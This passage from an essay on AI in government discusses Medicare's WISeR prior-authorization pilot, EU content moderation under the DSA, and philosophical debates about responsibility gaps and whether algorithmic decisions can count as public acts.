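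CMS knew early about problems at four of the six companies. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters the agency sent them between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all. Innovaccer, in Ohio, had missed an extended deadline for opening its website to doctors, and CMS threatened to withhold payment. Genzeon accepted full responsibility. Zyter blamed a compressed start and said it had been meeting its deadlines since the end of February. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed.

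Innovaccer had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was not ready, and said it would approve every request automatically until it was. If it did, a patient in Ohio could get an injection without any check while Virtix was refusing most requests in Washington, under a programme meant to enforce national rules. Each company runs its own algorithm, and how these algorithms reach their recommendations is also unknown. CMS and Humata, the company for Oklahoma, both declined to explain how Humata's algorithm works or what financial terms the company had negotiated, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*.

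CMS launched WISeR without first submitting it to Congress for review, which GAO found it should have done. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding the programme, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on December 11, 2026.

### Private rules for public speech

Facebook and TikTok govern speech on their platforms, though no agency hired them to do so. Each company writes its own rules, trains models to recognise posts that break them, and sets a score above which the software removes a post or shows it to fewer people. Human moderators may review doubtful cases and user complaints. Other models rank the remaining posts, which determines what most people see.

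The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires all but the smallest online platforms to send a record of each removal or restriction to a public database. In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs (2024) analysed two months of these records from social media companies, soon after the database opened in 2023. They found 156 million decisions, about 30 every second. In most cases, software both detected the post and made the decision.

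Platforms cite numbers like these to argue that they cannot be expected to check everything. They are right that they cannot be expected to read every post before it appears. A law that required this would end open posting, and a company liable for every post would delete anything slightly risky. The DSA therefore forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor, and it protects platforms from liability for illegal posts they do not know about.

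The number of mistakes a platform makes depends on company policy as well as scale. Policy partly explains why, in the same two months, TikTok made over 350 times as many decisions per user as X, which reported using no automation for its decisions. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the company had been removing millions of posts a day and that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. At two million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes daily. Meta then announced that its software would stop searching for less serious violations and that the company would act on them only after someone reported them. With the same number of users, Meta chose a different balance between wrongful removals and missed violations.

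Scale also does not prevent a company from correcting mistakes afterwards, since only a fraction of users complain. Under the DSA, a platform that removes or restricts a post must give its author a reason and disclose whether software made the decision. The author then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform must not use software alone to decide the complaint. If the complaint fails, the author can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator, usually at little or no cost. The body's decision does not bind the platform, but the author can still go to court. People who reported a post can use the same routes if the platform leaves it up.

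These routes give users a substantial remedy for wrongful removal. Before they existed, recovering a post could depend on publicity. Facebook restored the napalm photograph in 2016 after an outcry that included Norway's prime minister. The routes do much less about what platforms promote. A user who thinks the ranking buries political news, or spreads lies about her town, has no decision to appeal. The DSA requires platforms to describe the main factors in their rankings, and the largest must offer a ranking that does not rely on profiling the user, but the company still chooses the factors. Whether human rights law limits that choice directly is disputed, because most of that law binds states.

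### What governments get in return

Companies can offer skills that agencies lack. CMS found more than 30 firms already selling technology for this kind of review, and building its own would have taken time. But a company's experience does not guarantee a working product, as the Ohio case showed. Governments can also build their own tools. Privacy International lists several built by the British government, including one that sorts responses to public consultations, although that one relies on an OpenAI model.

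CMS has good evidence that prior authorization saves money, but much less evidence that WISeR does. After CMS introduced advance checks for treatments such as eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, Medicare's half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million four years later. An evaluation of checks on routine ambulance journeys found no increase in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths. But the ordinary contractors handled prior authorization in Original Medicare, and CMS paid them for their costs. The results therefore support checking doubtful treatments in advance, but do not show that a company working for a share of the savings does it better. CMS described the evidence for using AI in this way as "nascent". Hospitals in Washington say they have hired staff to handle the paperwork, and CMS's calculation of savings would not include that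 expense.

Sill (2026), writing from a think tank that generally favours private provision, argues in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* that AI can speed up routine work, but that agencies should still answer for the systems their vendors run. In its first four months, however, WISeR was slower than what it replaced, at least at the University of Washington's hospitals.

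Contract penalties may be the best argument for using a company. CMS could set Innovaccer a deadline and threaten to withhold payment, which is harder for an agency to do to its own department. Some critics would object to private firms making these decisions even if they made them well, but an agency that can punish bad work has kept some control. Penalties work best for failures that the agency can easily see. CMS noticed within weeks that letters were missing and a website did not open, but a clinician's wrong refusal looks like a correct one until somebody reads the patient's file. CMS also keeps any money it withholds, so a patient who waited two months for an injection would have to bring her own claim for compensation, as people in Michigan did against the vendors of a system that had wrongly accused them of fraud.

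## The argument that nobody can be blamed, and the replies to it

A patient who brings such a claim may be told that nobody foresaw the refusal and nobody could have stopped it. Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, turned this kind of excuse into a philosophical argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). If he was right, nobody is to blame for some of the harm that automated decisions cause.

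### Matthias's argument

Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine answers for what it does. Matthias argued that this no longer works for machines that learn. His reasoning comes to five steps:

1. It is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. The makers and users of a machine that learns cannot predict what it will do, and they do not control it while it runs.
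3. So it is not fair to blame them for what it does.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
5. So when the machine does harm, there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Society could avoid the problem by giving up such machines, but Matthias thought this unrealistic. In his view, continuing to use them would leave a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

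He supported the second step with examples of several kinds of program, which Yeung describes. The makers of a neural network can find out what it will do only by testing it. A program that learns by trial and error keeps changing while it is in use, and its makers have to tolerate mistakes because it cannot improve without them. In genetic programming, the programmer builds a machine that writes other programs, and so gives up even the little control that the designer of a neural network keeps.

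Few philosophers dispute the fourth step. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that blame has a point only if it can affect whoever receives it, and no present machine can feel blame. Sarma (2026) supports the step differently in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, arguing that training a language model on human ratings puts every value on a single scale, so the model can give an action a low score but cannot treat it as forbidden. That account is open to dispute, but the fourth step does not depend on it.

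The second step is doubtful when the machine belongs to a public body. The program that stopped Ruth's allowance did not learn, and anyone with access to its code could have read the rule it applied. A model such as HART learns from old files and then stays fixed until someone retrains it, so its makers can test the same version that the police will use.

An agency can sometimes predict how many errors a model will make even if nobody can read how the model works. In the earlier example of 100,000 claimants, an agency that chose the loose threshold could have expected the model to flag about 9,800 honest people, though not which ones. Matthias's second step therefore holds only for individual cases. Officials who know the expected total cannot plead ignorance of the harm, although they may have had good reasons for accepting it. Matthias's argument is stronger when an agency cannot estimate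 the errors, as might happen with a software agent that decides for itself how to search several databases.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias found only one of four responsibility gaps, and that systems that do not learn can also cause gaps.

A culpability gap arises when people contribute to a wrong but each has a legitimate excuse. Suppose a city uses a fraud score produced by machine learning, and a payroll company changes the format of its files. The score starts to flag tenants who are paid weekly. The engineer tested it carefully on the old format, and the payroll company did not know that the city used its data. If nobody could reasonably have expected the problem, nobody is culpable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that bureaucracies and corporations produced such cases long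 before AI, though AI adds to them. They worry that people who can count on an excuse will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation.

Moral accountability is the everyday duty to answer when someone asks why you did something. A gap opens when people can no longer explain their own decisions, as when a doctor passes on a diagnosis from a system she does not understand. Similarly, the judge in *Loomis* could give his own reasons for the sentence but could not have explained why COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk.

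A public accountability gap arises when a public forum cannot get an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute this gap partly to discretion moving from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private firms and whose work the public rarely sees. They cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the systems several US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

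The fourth gap, in active responsibility, arises before anything goes wrong. The people who build or run a system may not recognise that preventing harm is part of their job, or they may know it but lack the skill or resolve to do it. Britain's tax authority seems to have failed in this way when it dropped its check against payroll records without adequately considering the effect on families, and a shortage of experienced staff can only have made the problem worse.

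Even if Matthias's argument is sound, it establishes only the first of these gaps. Ruth's head of housing must still explain to the council what happened, whatever excuse the engineer has. Machine learning also does not prevent an agency from keeping records, training its staff or refusing to buy software it cannot explain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that a technical fix for one gap may do little for the others. For example, software that can generate explanations of its decisions is of limited use to tenants if no committee ever asks for them.

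### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about government officials. The problem is that so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to say who is responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. He wanted to judge each official by what they had contributed and how freely and knowingly they had acted.

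The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. She listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without accepting liability for it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites her in warning that, with autonomous agents, responsibility may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite".

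The handbook chapter uses a ferry disaster to distinguish many hands from a true gap, in which nobody is to blame. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on March 6, 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted a warning light. Several people were to blame, but investigators had trouble working out how much blame each deserved. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, by contrast, treat many hands as a cause of culpability gaps.

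Each view can be right, depending on whether anyone in the chain did something wrong. In the ferry case, several people did. In Ruth's case, her employer and the tax office did nothing wrong. If the engineer's work was also reasonable, an investigator could trace every contribution and still find no one to blame. Probably more often, someone skipped a test or ignored a warning, and the files would show who. An agency that keeps poor files can therefore make an ordinary case of many hands look like a responsibility gap.

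### Who could have prevented it

Logicians have tried to define exactly who is responsible for an outcome. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) start from the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. On their strict interpretation, an agent is responsible for a bad outcome if it could have taken an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever everyone else did.

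Suppose a benefits agency checks each claimant against tax records and, separately, against bank data, and a different official owns each check. The agency sends a debt notice if either check flags the claimant. Both flag an honest man. Neither official alone could have stopped the notice, because the other's check would have triggered it anyway, so under the test nobody is responsible. If the agency sent notices only when both checks flagged someone, either official could have stopped this one, and under the test both would be responsible.

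The word "guaranteed" makes the test even stricter than this suggests. If the checks run independently and only the tax check flags the man, its owner is still not responsible under the test. Clearing him would in fact have prevented the notice, but it would not have guaranteed that no notice went out, because the bank check might have flagged him. If the bank unit sees the tax result before it acts, the result of the test changes only when the tax check has cleared the man and the bank check flags him. The owner of the bank check is then responsible, because clearing him would have guaranteed that no notice went out.

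| Checks that flag the man | Either is enough, checks run separately | Either is enough, bank unit sees the tax result first | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax check only | Nobody | Nobody | No notice |
| Bank check only | Nobody | Owner of the bank check | No notice |
| Both | Nobody | Nobody | Both owners |

Putting the checks in order therefore closes part of the gap. For the rest, Jiang and Naumov use second-order responsibility, meaning responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. In the table's third column, the owner of the tax check has it whenever that check flags the man, because if the check had cleared him, an owner would have been responsible for any notice. Jiang and Naumov prove that when several agents each act once in a fixed order, someone is always responsible at some level, and that the number of levels never exceeds the number of agents. In a chain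 of ten departments, that could mean tenth-order responsibility, which would be hard to explain to the person who received the notice.

Another approach is to blame the smallest group whose members could have prevented the outcome by acting together. In this example, that group is the two owners, and each can then blame the other.

A second paper, *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), applies the test to a real public procedure. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a clemency board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the state executes the prisoner, and DNA evidence later proves his innocence, then by this test neither the board nor the governor is responsible. The board could not have guaranteed his survival, because the governor might still have refused clemency. The governor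 could not have guaranteed it either, having no power to overrule the board.

If the board had ignored good evidence, most people would still blame it for doing its own part badly, whatever the governor might have done. The test depends only on whether someone had the power to prevent the outcome, not on whether they acted wrongly or what they knew.

The test's result also depends on whom the modeller includes. The table leaves out the director who decided that notices would go out without anyone reading them. She could have guaranteed that the system sent no notices by keeping it switched off, so if she were included, she would be responsible under the test for every wrong one. But so would the minister who could have cancelled the whole programme. The power to prevent something is a good reason to question someone about it, but it does not prove fault.

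With two checks, a small table is enough to find the combinations of results that would leave nobody responsible. Jiang and Naumov show that the general problem belongs to a class for which computer scientists expect no efficient method, so a department with dozens of linked checks may be unable to work out these combinations in advance.

### A theorem about shares of responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a more ambitious claim. For some combinations of people and AI agents, they argue, there is no legitimate way to divide up responsibility at all. They require any division to satisfy four axioms:

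1. Only those whose actions affected the outcome have a share (attributability).
2. Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did and knew (the foreseeability bound).
3. At least one share is larger than some fixed minimum (non-vacuity).
4. The shares add up to 100 percent (completeness).

The theorem concerns feedback loops that contain both people and AI agents, such as one in which an official reacts to an agent's output and the agent adapts to the reaction. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure each agent's autonomy by multiplying the proportion of its actions that fall outside what its supervisor would approve by the proportion of its beliefs that the supervisor could not infer. Λ is the lowest autonomy score among the agents in these loops, and n is the number of people and AI agents in the smallest loop.

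According to the paper, no member of the loop can foresee certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. Under the second axiom, their shares can then add up to no more than

n × (1 − Λ)

If the members' maximum shares add up to less than 100 percent, the fourth axiom fails. Nobody outside the loop can take the remainder, because these outcomes by definition depend only on the members, and the first axiom excludes everyone else. The contradiction arises whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of members, and it doesn't require the third axiom. For a loop of one official and two agents, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.70, each member can bear at most 30 percent of the responsibility, which leaves 10 percent that nobody bears.

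The proof also assumes that each agent's behaviour combines a part that follows human wishes with an autonomous part. It assumes that anyone who can affect an outcome has some ability to foresee it, that anyone who can foresee it has some ability to affect it, and that the feedback settles into a single stable state. Tests of the formulas on 3,000 computer-generated systems show that the model is consistent, but not that any real agency resembles it.

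The conclusion depends mostly on the second axiom, which limits a person's responsibility for an outcome to the probability they foresaw. Someone who loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins it and fires at a stranger foresees a one-in-six chance of death, but few people would hold him only one-sixth responsible if the stranger died.

The limit of 1 − Λ is also doubtful. The proof accounts for how much a person's information helps predict the outcome, but appears to leave out how common the outcome is. If 40 percent of an agency's debt notices are wrong every year, everyone involved can foresee a wrong notice with 40 percent probability, even if they understand nothing about the agents that produce the notices. Three people with that much foresight are enough to reach 100 percent.

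The other axioms are also open to question. Courts often hold each of several wrongdoers liable for an entire loss, so legal responsibility need not come in shares that add up to 100 percent. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility result no longer holds if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. The model also does not account for the director who decided to create the loop, although in any real agency that decision would affect everything that followed.

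In one of the paper's own examples, twenty elected officials and staff use four AI systems to draft policy, summarise public comments, analyse the effects of regulation and handle correspondence. The officials review everything before they act, and the systems do not adapt to the officials' reactions during the same decision. Because there is no loop, the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the systems are. It would not apply to Ruth's program or to HART either. The theorem may matter more for future AI agents, and an agency could act on it by preventing its AI agents from adapting to their reviewers while a case is open.

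### Choosing to deploy the system

Many critics of Matthias reply that even if nobody controlled what the machine did, somebody chose to use it. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, compare this to drunk driving. The driver may have been unable to control the car when it crashed, but he had control when he decided to drink. They name Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs among the philosophers who doubt for this kind of reason that responsibility gaps exist. Johannes Himmelreich argued similarly in 2019 that military commanders can have enough control over autonomous weapons to be responsible for the harm the weapons do.

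The handbook chapter's example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She could not steer during the seizure, but she knew the risk when she got into the car. The chapter concludes that causing an outcome, deciding freely and knowing the risk are enough for moral responsibility, and that continuing control is not required. It concedes that a responsibility gap may remain if nobody could or should have foreseen the harm.

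This reply works well against a public body. A city that lets a program stop payments knows that income records contain errors and that some tenants will lose money they are owed. The reply works less well against individuals, because the person who chooses a system is rarely the person who uses it. Councillors approve a budget, a manager signs the contract, and a caseworker has to work with whatever appears on the screen. The caseworker is more like a passenger than the driver with epilepsy, though blame often falls on whoever was closest to the decision.

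Deploying a risky system is also not always wrong. In a 2016 paper that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. They would accept the same for machines if the risk of failure were as low as technology allows and each person's risk were kept small. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this argument assumes what is in dispute, because nobody has settled which precautions are reasonable for AI.

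For a fraud model, "as low as technology allows" does not set a standard. An agency can always accuse fewer honest people by raising the threshold, until it accuses nobody, if it accepts more fraud. Somebody has to choose the threshold and can be asked to justify that choice. Building codes set such limits for bridges, but most justice systems have never stated how many false alarms they will accept.

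Himmelreich says that a responsibility gap occurs when something that can act but cannot be responsible does a thing, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human who had done the same would have been responsible. A clerk who applied the 10 percent rule by hand would also have stopped Ruth's allowance. If the rule bound her, she would have had a good excuse, so replacing her with a program did not create a gap. A caseworker who was free to phone the employer first would have had no such excuse. How much responsibility automation removes therefore depends on how much discretion officials had before it was introduced.

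Some systems may outlast everyone who chose them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* imagines an AI that people trust to settle a certain kind of dispute and that keeps running after its owner is gone. Everyone who approved a government program can leave too, but the agency still exists, and somebody there can decide each year whether to renew the contract. Continuing to use a system is also a choice, and usually a better-informed one than the original purchase, because the agency has since received complaints.

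### The person who was harmed

Yeung objects that Matthias considers only whether the people behind the machine deserve blame, and leaves out the victim, whose interests also count in law. She quotes the legal philosopher Peter Cane, who calls responsibility "a relational phenomenon". A legislature has to decide how to balance one person's freedom to act against another's safety, and the fact that a machine can learn does not settle that question.

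This does not refute Matthias on blame, since an engineer who could not have known is still not culpable. But he also concluded that makers and operators cannot be held liable, and that does not follow. Liability for negligence depends on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm, whatever the defendant actually knew, and responsibility for rights violations generally does not require fault.

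Asking what a reasonable person would have foreseen raises its own difficulty, because the answer depends on how the event is described. Yeung's example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in 2018. She was pushing a bicycle with shopping bags on the handlebars, and the car mistook her for another vehicle. Its developers could hardly have foreseen that particular mistake, but they could have foreseen that the car would sometimes misjudge an unusually shaped object and that someone might die as a result.

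Ruth's city could say that it never imagined an employer paying January's wages in December. Her lawyer would say that employers sometimes pay early or late, and that a program comparing monthly figures was bound to get some of those months wrong. The lawyer's broader description seems fairer, since a caseworker with a few years' experience would have known this. What counts as foreseeable also changes with experience, so the first city to run such a program through a December may have an excuse that later cities lack.

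Considering only the accused can reduce the victim's compensation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked mock jurors to divide the fault for a harm among the parties, first with the AI system as one of them and then without it, which meant reassigning the AI's share. If that share goes to the company that deployed the system or to the user, they are likely to pay more, but if it goes to the victim, the victim is likely to receive less. The paper compares deploying an AI agent to hiring an employee. An employer generally cannot escape liability by arguing that an employee acted on their own initiative, and the same rule would stop companies from using an agent's autonomy as an excuse.

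### Taking responsibility voluntarily

Perhaps someone could fill the gap by volunteering to take responsibility. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener assumes that gaps exist and asks whether people can take responsibility simply by saying so, as they give consent. He rejects an earlier proposal that a military commander should accept blame in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. He argues instead that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system causes, even after it has happened.

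For public officials this adds little, because they already have a duty to explain what their agency did. It could matter more for vendors, who usually owe the public no explanation. But an offer that depends on goodwill is unreliable. Of the two Medicare contractors with missing decision letters, Genzeon accepted full responsibility and Zyter blamed a compressed start. Patients in New Jersey and Arizona had the same need for a decision, and neither company's answer gave them any further rights. A contract that required every vendor to explain its errors to the people affected would help them more than Genzeon's candour.

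### Whether a gap can be acceptable, or even good

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks people who worry about responsibility gaps to say more precisely when they occur and to explain why they would be bad. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that it makes no sense to ask why a gap would be bad, because a gap in responsibility that troubled nobody would not be a gap. This is true if “gap” already means that someone ought to answer and nobody can, but it does not show that any actual case fits that definition, or how much is lost when one does.

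The handbook chapter argues that little may be lost if nobody can be blamed. One purpose of blame is to prevent a repeat, and a programmer can do that by correcting the software, without anybody being punished. Another is to affirm that the victim matters, which people can also do in other ways. The chapter's example is a funeral, which honours the dead whether or not anyone is guilty. An apology and prompt repayment might do as much for Ruth. But doing without blame makes it more important to assign the duty to repair, because if no one at the city has a duty to change the program before next December, it may well stop her allowance again.

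Munch and colleagues go further and argue that a responsibility gap is always good in one respect. In their example, a government must choose whether human officials or an AI system will decide applications for financial aid from people with modest means. Both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes. When an official wrongly refuses an application, the applicant loses money they are owed and the official is responsible for a wrong. When the system wrongly refuses one, only the first of these bad things happens, assuming that gaps exist.

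Being responsible for a wrong is bad partly because of what follows from it, such as guilt or dismissal. Munch and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Victor Tadros, think it is also bad in itself. They ask the reader to imagine having a daughter who has been in a fight. She and the other girl have the same injuries, neither remembers anything, and the only recording is damaged, so nobody will ever learn who attacked whom. A parent would still hope she had acted in self-defence, which suggests that the parent cares about more than blame and punishment.

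They claim only one reason in favour of automation, which other reasons may outweigh, and they accept that it may be best to avoid responsibility gaps in most real cases. Even so, their example leaves out much of what matters in an aid office. Officials who know they will have to answer for careless refusals have a reason to read the file, so removing responsibility may also change the number of mistakes. And a careful official who makes an honest mistake is not guilty of much, so a gap would spare her little.

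Another problem is that the official is spared some guilt while the applicant loses a person who would have had to answer to them. An aid office could give its staff most of the same relief by promising not to punish honest mistakes and having the department itself explain each wrong refusal and pay the applicant what they are owed.

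## Whether a machine's decision can be the public's decision

Suppose Ruth's city fixes its program. The new version makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did, the housing department explains every decision, and anyone who wrongly loses money gets it back within days. Some philosophers and lawyers think the program's output may still not count as the community's act, because a community acts through its officials when it stops a tenant's allowance.

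In Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955), a computer questions a single voter and calculates from the answers how the whole country would have voted. Even if the calculation were always right, many readers would feel that nobody had held an election. Whether an automated housing decision is similar depends on what makes a decision public.

### Acting in the public's name

Two Israeli legal scholars developed this view in an argument about prisons. Dorfman and Harel, in *The Case Against Privatization*, claimed that a company can do exactly what the state orders without carrying out the state's order. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

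1. Punishment expresses the community's condemnation of a crime.
2. Only someone who acts in the community's name can express it.
3. Orders leave a great deal open. A guard still has to decide whom to search and how to discipline a prisoner.
4. To act in the community's name, the guard has to settle such matters by the public's view of what should happen, and not by his own.
5. A company's employees are not in a position to do this.
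6. So confinement in a private prison is not the state's punishment, even if conditions are identical to those in a public one.

The fourth step seems to require guards to consult the public all day. In *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, a critical review of the pair's book *Reclaiming the Public*, Volokh (2026) explains how the pair avoid this. Officials defer to the public if they belong to a "community of practice", a group that works out together what the public interest requires, and if elected politicians can step in at any time to change how the group works. Citizens then share responsibility for what the officials do. They can't be prosecuted for it, but they are not entitled to be indifferent to it.

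Dorfman and Harel apply the full argument to punishment and war, and leave open what else it covers. For other services, they make the weaker claim in *Against Privatization as Such* (2015) that privatisation cuts the link between citizens and decisions and so erodes citizens' sense of shared responsibility. A government should count this as a drawback, which good results may outweigh. The weaker claim probably applies to housing allowances, since stopping one condemns nobody unless the government alleges fraud in the letter.

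Israel's Supreme Court had already rejected private prisons for a different reason. A 2004 plan would have let a contractor build and run a prison near Be'er Sheva for $50 a day per inmate, according to I-CONnect's *Israeli Supreme Court says Privatized Prisons Unconstitutional* (2009). On November 19, 2009, in *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance*, the court struck the law down by eight votes to one, relying on the country's Basic Law on human dignity and liberty. The majority held that the company's economic motives made the arrangement a violation of prisoners' rights, even if the company treated prisoners just as a public prison would. Justice Edmond Levy dissented because he thought the state had merely exchanged its powers for powers of supervision, and that the court should wait to see how the prison worked.

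The majority's reason does not easily apply to software, because a program written by a city's own staff earns nobody a profit. It applies much better to Medicare's WISeR contractors, who earn money from each refusal that stands. Dorfman and Harel's argument covers charities as well as companies, so it does not depend on profit. They have since applied it to algorithms.

### From prisons to programs

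Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that a decision made by an AI algorithm cannot count as one made in the public's name. They hold that a public decision has to be transparent and open to challenge and public participation, for which they coin the word "particitability". They think algorithms often fail these conditions for structural reasons that better engineering would not remove. Even an algorithm that decided more accurately than any judge could leave the public with no part in the decision.

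Ruth's program could meet all three conditions. The council could publish the 10 percent rule, debate it with tenants in the room, and let any tenant contest the result. "Structural" is therefore too strong a word for hand-coded systems, though it may fit learned ones. With a large neural network, the council could still debate whether to use it and how many false alarms to accept, but not why it weighed a fact about Ruth as it did.

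In *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, Frost (2024) argues that machine learning weakens public administrations' ability to track the public's many-sided view of its own interests. On her account, they do this through constant exchange among officials, and between officials and elected representatives. Much of what they share is practical knowledge that nobody has written down. She argues that machine learning weakens this exchange because it works on a different kind of knowledge, and that the problem would probably remain even if engineers made the models unbiased and transparent.

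An office of caseworkers illustrates her point. In December, one of them might mention a tenant whose income has doubled. A colleague has two similar files, and a third remembers that a local cleaning firm pays early before the holidays. They hold the letters back and tell the councillor responsible for housing that the rule needs an exception. Ruth's program handled each tenant separately, and no one was there to compare the cases.

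Frost's account would require a city to keep officials who know the cases, talk to one another and can change the practice. Having a person approve outputs one by one would not be enough. Her account is persuasive about what automation can destroy, but it seems to describe a good office. Automation has much less to destroy in an office where overworked caseworkers close files to meet a quota and never speak to a councillor.

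### Whether officials meet the standard

Volokh bases an objection on the comparison with real institutions. Dorfman and Harel accept that an independent election commission can be public even though politicians may not direct it, because the community has chosen to insulate it from them. They allow many reasons for such a choice, including expertise and the need for long-term thinking. Volokh sees nothing in the theory that limits this exception. If a community may give decisions to experts it cannot direct, it is hard to see why it may not give some to a program, which a council can at least amend.

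Juries are an even more awkward case. A guilty verdict is about as public as a decision can be, but jurors apply their own views of what is reasonable and have no shared practice with other juries, and it would be a crime for a politician to try to guide them.

Dorfman and Harel also concede that a company's employees could count as public officials if they met the two conditions, though they call the case "fantastic". Volokh concludes that they object to a certain form of organisation, which may exist inside or outside government. By the same reasoning, to meet their conditions when it uses software, a city must keep the program under people who understand it and whom elected politicians can direct, which is easier with some programs than with others.

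Other critics of the prison argument focus on discretion. Guards in a public prison may follow their profession's norms even where the public would disagree, and politicians may let them. It is unclear why these guards speak for the public any more than a private prison that closely follows the public's wishes does. Dorfman and Harel can answer that politicians could intervene in the public prison. But a contract can give politicians the same power over a private one, and a power that nobody uses seems a weak reason to say that the guards act in the public's name.

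The politicians' unused power does make them responsible for what happens. But being answerable for something is different from having decided it. A parent may pay for a window their child broke without having chosen to break it. Similarly, a city that adopts an automated system is surely answerable for its outputs, but it has not thereby decided them. This distinction helps answer a common defence of automation, that an official who adopts a system makes its outputs public acts.

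An output expresses the city's own decision to the extent that the city controlled it. A man who writes an apology and asks a friend to read it out has apologised. If he pays a company to send whatever apology it thinks suitable, the person he hurt may reasonably feel that he hasn't. A council that debated the 10 percent margin and wrote it into the rules is like the man who wrote his own apology. A city that accepted the vendor's usual setting without asking about it is closer to the man who paid the company, even though both cities run the same code.

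This also answers the objection that rule-bound clerks exercise no more judgement than a program. The city makes its decision when it writes the rule that binds them, so automating their work takes little away. With a learned model, perhaps no one ever wrote the rule. A clerk could also tell a supervisor that the rule was producing absurd results in December, which matters on Frost's account even if the supervisor usually ignored the warning.

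### Explaining power to the people who granted it

An account based on explanation depends less on officials' attitudes. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) argues that good results do not by themselves justify power over other people. Those who hold power must also use it within proper limits and have the right to use it. In his view, that right comes from the authorisation of the people subject to the power. Those people must be able to check that both conditions are met, and they need explanations to do so.

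Lazar gives the example of a town that appoints a thousand litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders someone to pick up litter, but cannot prove that he is a constable. Lazar thinks the stranger has no authority, even though the town really did choose him, because nobody can verify it.

He concludes that governments owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person affected. Most arguments for explanation put that person first. Lazar's approach has a practical advantage, since an agency can often satisfy it by explaining the system as a whole, without writing an essay on each case. The explanation has to be one that a reasonably competent citizen can follow. It should cover:

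- which rules the system applies, and whether programmers changed them to suit the software
- what data it learned from, and whether that data is proper evidence for the decision
- whether it treats like cases alike
- whether a trivial change in the data, or an equally good model, would have reversed the result
- which people contributed to the decision, and who authorised each of them, in a chain leading back to the voters

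Ruth's city would fail on the last item if a vendor's engineer picked the margin. Social media platforms that enforce copyright would also fail on it. Governments leave this enforcement to the platforms, which Lazar says remove too much to avoid liability. In his view, the platforms are rewriting copyright law without anyone's authorisation.

Lazar also argues that explanation is part of self-government. He imagines a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. Someone who made the same choices and understood why they were right would be more in charge of their life. Likewise, a community whose agencies act on scores that nobody understands governs itself less, even if the results are good.

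Citizens who know the reasons for a decision may still depend on whoever can interpret those reasons. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* makes this criticism of transparency and of "counterfactual" explanations, which tell people what would have changed the result. A letter might accurately tell Ruth that the city would have kept paying her if her December income had been a few hundred dollars lower, but this would not help her judge whether 10 percent is a sensible margin. Pamuk wants explanations that help the public scrutinise the power behind the system. Lazar's list would partly do this, but somebody independent of the agency would have to be able to use it.

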